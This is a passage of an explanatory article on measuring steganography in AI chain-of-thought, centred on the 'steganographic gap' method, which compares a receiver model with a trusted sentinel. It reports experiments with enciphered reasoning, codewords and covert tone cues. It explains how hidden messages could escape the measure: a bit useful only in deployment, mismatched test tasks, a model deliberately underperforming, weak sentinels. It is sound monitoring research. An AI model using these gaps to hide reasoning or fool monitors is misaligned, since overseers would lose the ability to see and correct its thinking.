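A large difference would also be ambiguous, because the paraphraser might have dropped a necessary step or used a style that was harder for the base model to learn. Roger tried to limit both problems by asking for common formatting and discarding paraphrases more than 25% longer or shorter than the original. Accuracy was slightly lower when the paraphraser worked on the reasoning in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent.

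A more direct test would paraphrase each paragraph while the model is still solving the problem, before it can use anything hidden there. However, in an exploratory test, asking Claude to divide its thoughts into labelled blocks lowered its accuracy by 7% even without paraphrasing, so a fall in accuracy would not be good evidence of a code.

Anthropic has repeated the training test on newer models. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the original and paraphrased reasoning gave nearly identical results, with about 86% of maths problems solved. This is some evidence against codes in the wording of maths solutions, but it is little evidence either way about signals in the meaning.

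### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues look at what readers can do with a text instead. They start from usable information, the improvement in a reader's results from having the text:

I = best average score with the text − best average score without it

"Best" means the best that readers with a given ability and knowledge can do. The monitor chooses the task and the score, for example the percentage of maths problems solved. An encrypted solution contains all the information in the original, but none of it is usable to a reader without the key.

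The monitor compares two readers. The receiver may know the code, and when the worry is that a model hides its own reasoning, the receiver is the model itself. The other reader, which Anwar and colleagues call the sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The steganographic gap is the receiver's usable information minus the sentinel's. Dividing it by the receiver's usable information gives the normalised gap:

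normalised gap = 1 − I_sentinel / I_receiver

If both readers solve 50% of the problems without the text, and the text raises the receiver to 90% and the sentinel to 60%, the usable information is 40 points for the receiver and 10 for the sentinel. The gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75, so three-quarters of the receiver's benefit is unavailable to the sentinel. A normalised gap of 0 means that both benefit equally, 1 means that only the receiver benefits, and a negative value means that the sentinel benefits more.

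The classical definition of security is a special case in which the task is to tell texts with hidden messages from ordinary ones, and the receiver can always do so. The normalised gap is then 1 minus the total variation distance between the distributions of the two kinds of text. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap, so a perfectly hidden message gives the largest possible gap. If the KL divergence is at most 0.02 nats, the normalised gap is at least 0.9.

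### Experiments with known codes

Anwar and colleagues first simulated a code by shifting each letter in some of the words of a chain of thought 13 places along the alphabet. The receiver saw the original, and the sentinel saw the enciphered version. Both were Qwen2.5-14B and had to answer without writing any reasoning of their own. The table shows the normalised gap, calculated from the paper's published scores.

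| Words enciphered | Tracking coin flips | School maths | Harder exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gap grows steadily, but a code that affects a fifth of the words produces almost no gap on two of the three tasks. The sentinel can usually fill in the missing words from the rest of the text.

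In a more realistic test, models tracked a series of coin flips. One was trained to use four codewords for heads and tails, another was trained to use two of the same four, and a third used plain language.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | Plain language | 0.92 |
| Two codewords | Plain language | 0.70 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |

When the receiver and sentinel were the same model, the gap was close to zero. The sentinels in the last two rows each faced two unfamiliar codewords, but the sentinel that already knew the other two codewords did much better. So counting unknown words is a poor way to judge what a reader can understand, compared with testing it directly.

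The gap also narrowed when Anwar and colleagues made the sentinel keep reasoning about the text for longer before answering, and it worked out the meaning of the codewords more often.

They then trained a small model to paraphrase the four-codeword reasoning, rewarding it for reducing the gap and penalising it if the receiver's results got worse. The normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06 because the sentinel's benefit rose from 4 to 48 points while the receiver's stayed at 51. The paraphraser had therefore translated the codewords into plain language instead of destroying them. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the receiver's results left the gap at 0.91. Training a paraphraser to reduce the gap requires a known receiver, a suitable sentinel and problems with known answers.

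In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write loan summaries in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality, without mentioning the nationality. With the summary, both the trained model and an untrained sentinel made the right loan decision 88% of the time. The summary improved the trained model's accuracy by 11 points and the sentinel's by about 22, which gives a normalised gap of −1. When the task was to name the applicant's nationality, the summary helped neither of them and the gap was zero. By this definition the tone was a public cue, although a person skimming the summaries might still have missed the bias.

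Whether a cue counts as public depends on the sentinel. In the experiment with six cues, the sentinel had learned to judge loans from 1,500 ordinary summaries. It did not fully use the favourable or unfavourable descriptions, and the gap was 28 points. Across all six cues, the gap ranged from 27 to 52 points, including the two cues that paraphrasing had barely affected.

### When the gap misses a message

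The method has three conditions. The monitor must be able to copy the text and show it to both readers, it must be able to observe their responses without causing real harm, and the message must affect those responses during the test. A chain of thought usually meets the first two, because another model can read it and act on it in a simulated environment, but the third is harder to guarantee.

Suppose the right answer is the result of a fair coin toss, and a hidden bit shows whether it matches a second toss that the receiver will see only later. During the test, the hidden bit is useless even to the receiver, so the gap is zero. Once the receiver sees the second toss, it gets the answer right every time, while the sentinel is still right only half the time. The normalised gap is then 1, although the text is the same. Anwar and colleagues prove that such a message can exist for any fixed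 test setting. The information the receiver lacks during the test could be a file that exists only in deployment, or a sign that the evaluation is over.

A gap can also go unnoticed if it is measured on the wrong task. Anwar and colleagues enciphered every word of the school maths solutions but left the digits alone. The normalised gap for solving the problems was only 0.01, because the sentinel could still use the numbers. The gap was 0.99 when the task was to spot remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode", which they had planted in half of the solutions.

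They prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message leaves no gap on any of them. Such a message can't help with any task on the list, so adding tasks may reduce the sender's options but never increases them. A watermark that only identifies the model leaves no gap on ordinary tasks, however many bits it carries, while a single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it determines the answer. In statistical detection, by contrast, a smaller payload is generally harder to find.

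A model that recognises the test could deliberately do badly as the receiver. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be hard to do convincingly, because a model that ignored its own reasoning would look suspicious, and it would have no information about how well the sentinel had done. Using several undisclosed sentinels would make it harder still.

The normalised gap is also unreliable when the text barely helps the receiver, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Anwar and colleagues chose tasks on which written reasoning helped considerably. Fewer tasks would meet that condition for newer models that can solve hard problems without written reasoning.

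### The difficulty of finding an equal reader

A gap can appear without any hidden code if the sentinel is less able than the receiver. In one example from Anwar and colleagues, the text is a noisy measurement that lets a competent reader guess a yes-or-no answer correctly 69% of the time. A sentinel that can't interpret the measurement is right only 50% of the time, which produces a gap of 19 points.

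A weaker sentinel can also make a real code harder to detect. When Anwar and colleagues used a sentinel with 3 billion parameters instead of 14 billion, it solved only 15% of the school maths problems without help, compared with the receiver's 32%. It had more to gain from plain reasoning, so the normalised gap was −0.32 before any words were enciphered. The gap was still slightly negative when a quarter of the words were enciphered.

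A sentinel with general ability similar to the receiver's may not be enough either. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher and tested whether other models could find a secret in it. After 5,000 training examples, the normalised gap was 0.10 with ordinary GPT-4.1 as the sentinel and 0.65 with GPT-5. After 6,000, it was 1.00 with GPT-5. But GPT-5 often returned an empty answer when given the enciphered text, possibly because of its safety training, so at least part of its gap reflects empty answers rather than failed attempts to decode. GPT-4.1 may have done better because it shared habits with the receiver, which is a problem if the sentinel is meant to be a reader that doesn't know the code.

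In the six-cue experiment, the sentinel was right only 48% of the time on summaries with upper- or lower-case headings, partly because their style was unfamiliar. After the sentinel rewrote these summaries in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%, close to its 68% on ordinary summaries. Without this rewriting step, the monitor would have overestimated the gap by about 17 points.

Paraphrasing should therefore use a model too weak to preserve the code, while measuring the steganographic gap should use a sentinel as capable as the model under test. For the world's most capable model, the only equally capable sentinel may be a copy of that model, which would also be able to decode the hidden messages.

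Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several sentinels of different abilities, since a gap that persists with very capable readers is stronger evidence of a code. People could also serve as the sentinel. The gap would then measure how much useful information a text contains that people can't use, whether or not it was hidden on purpose.
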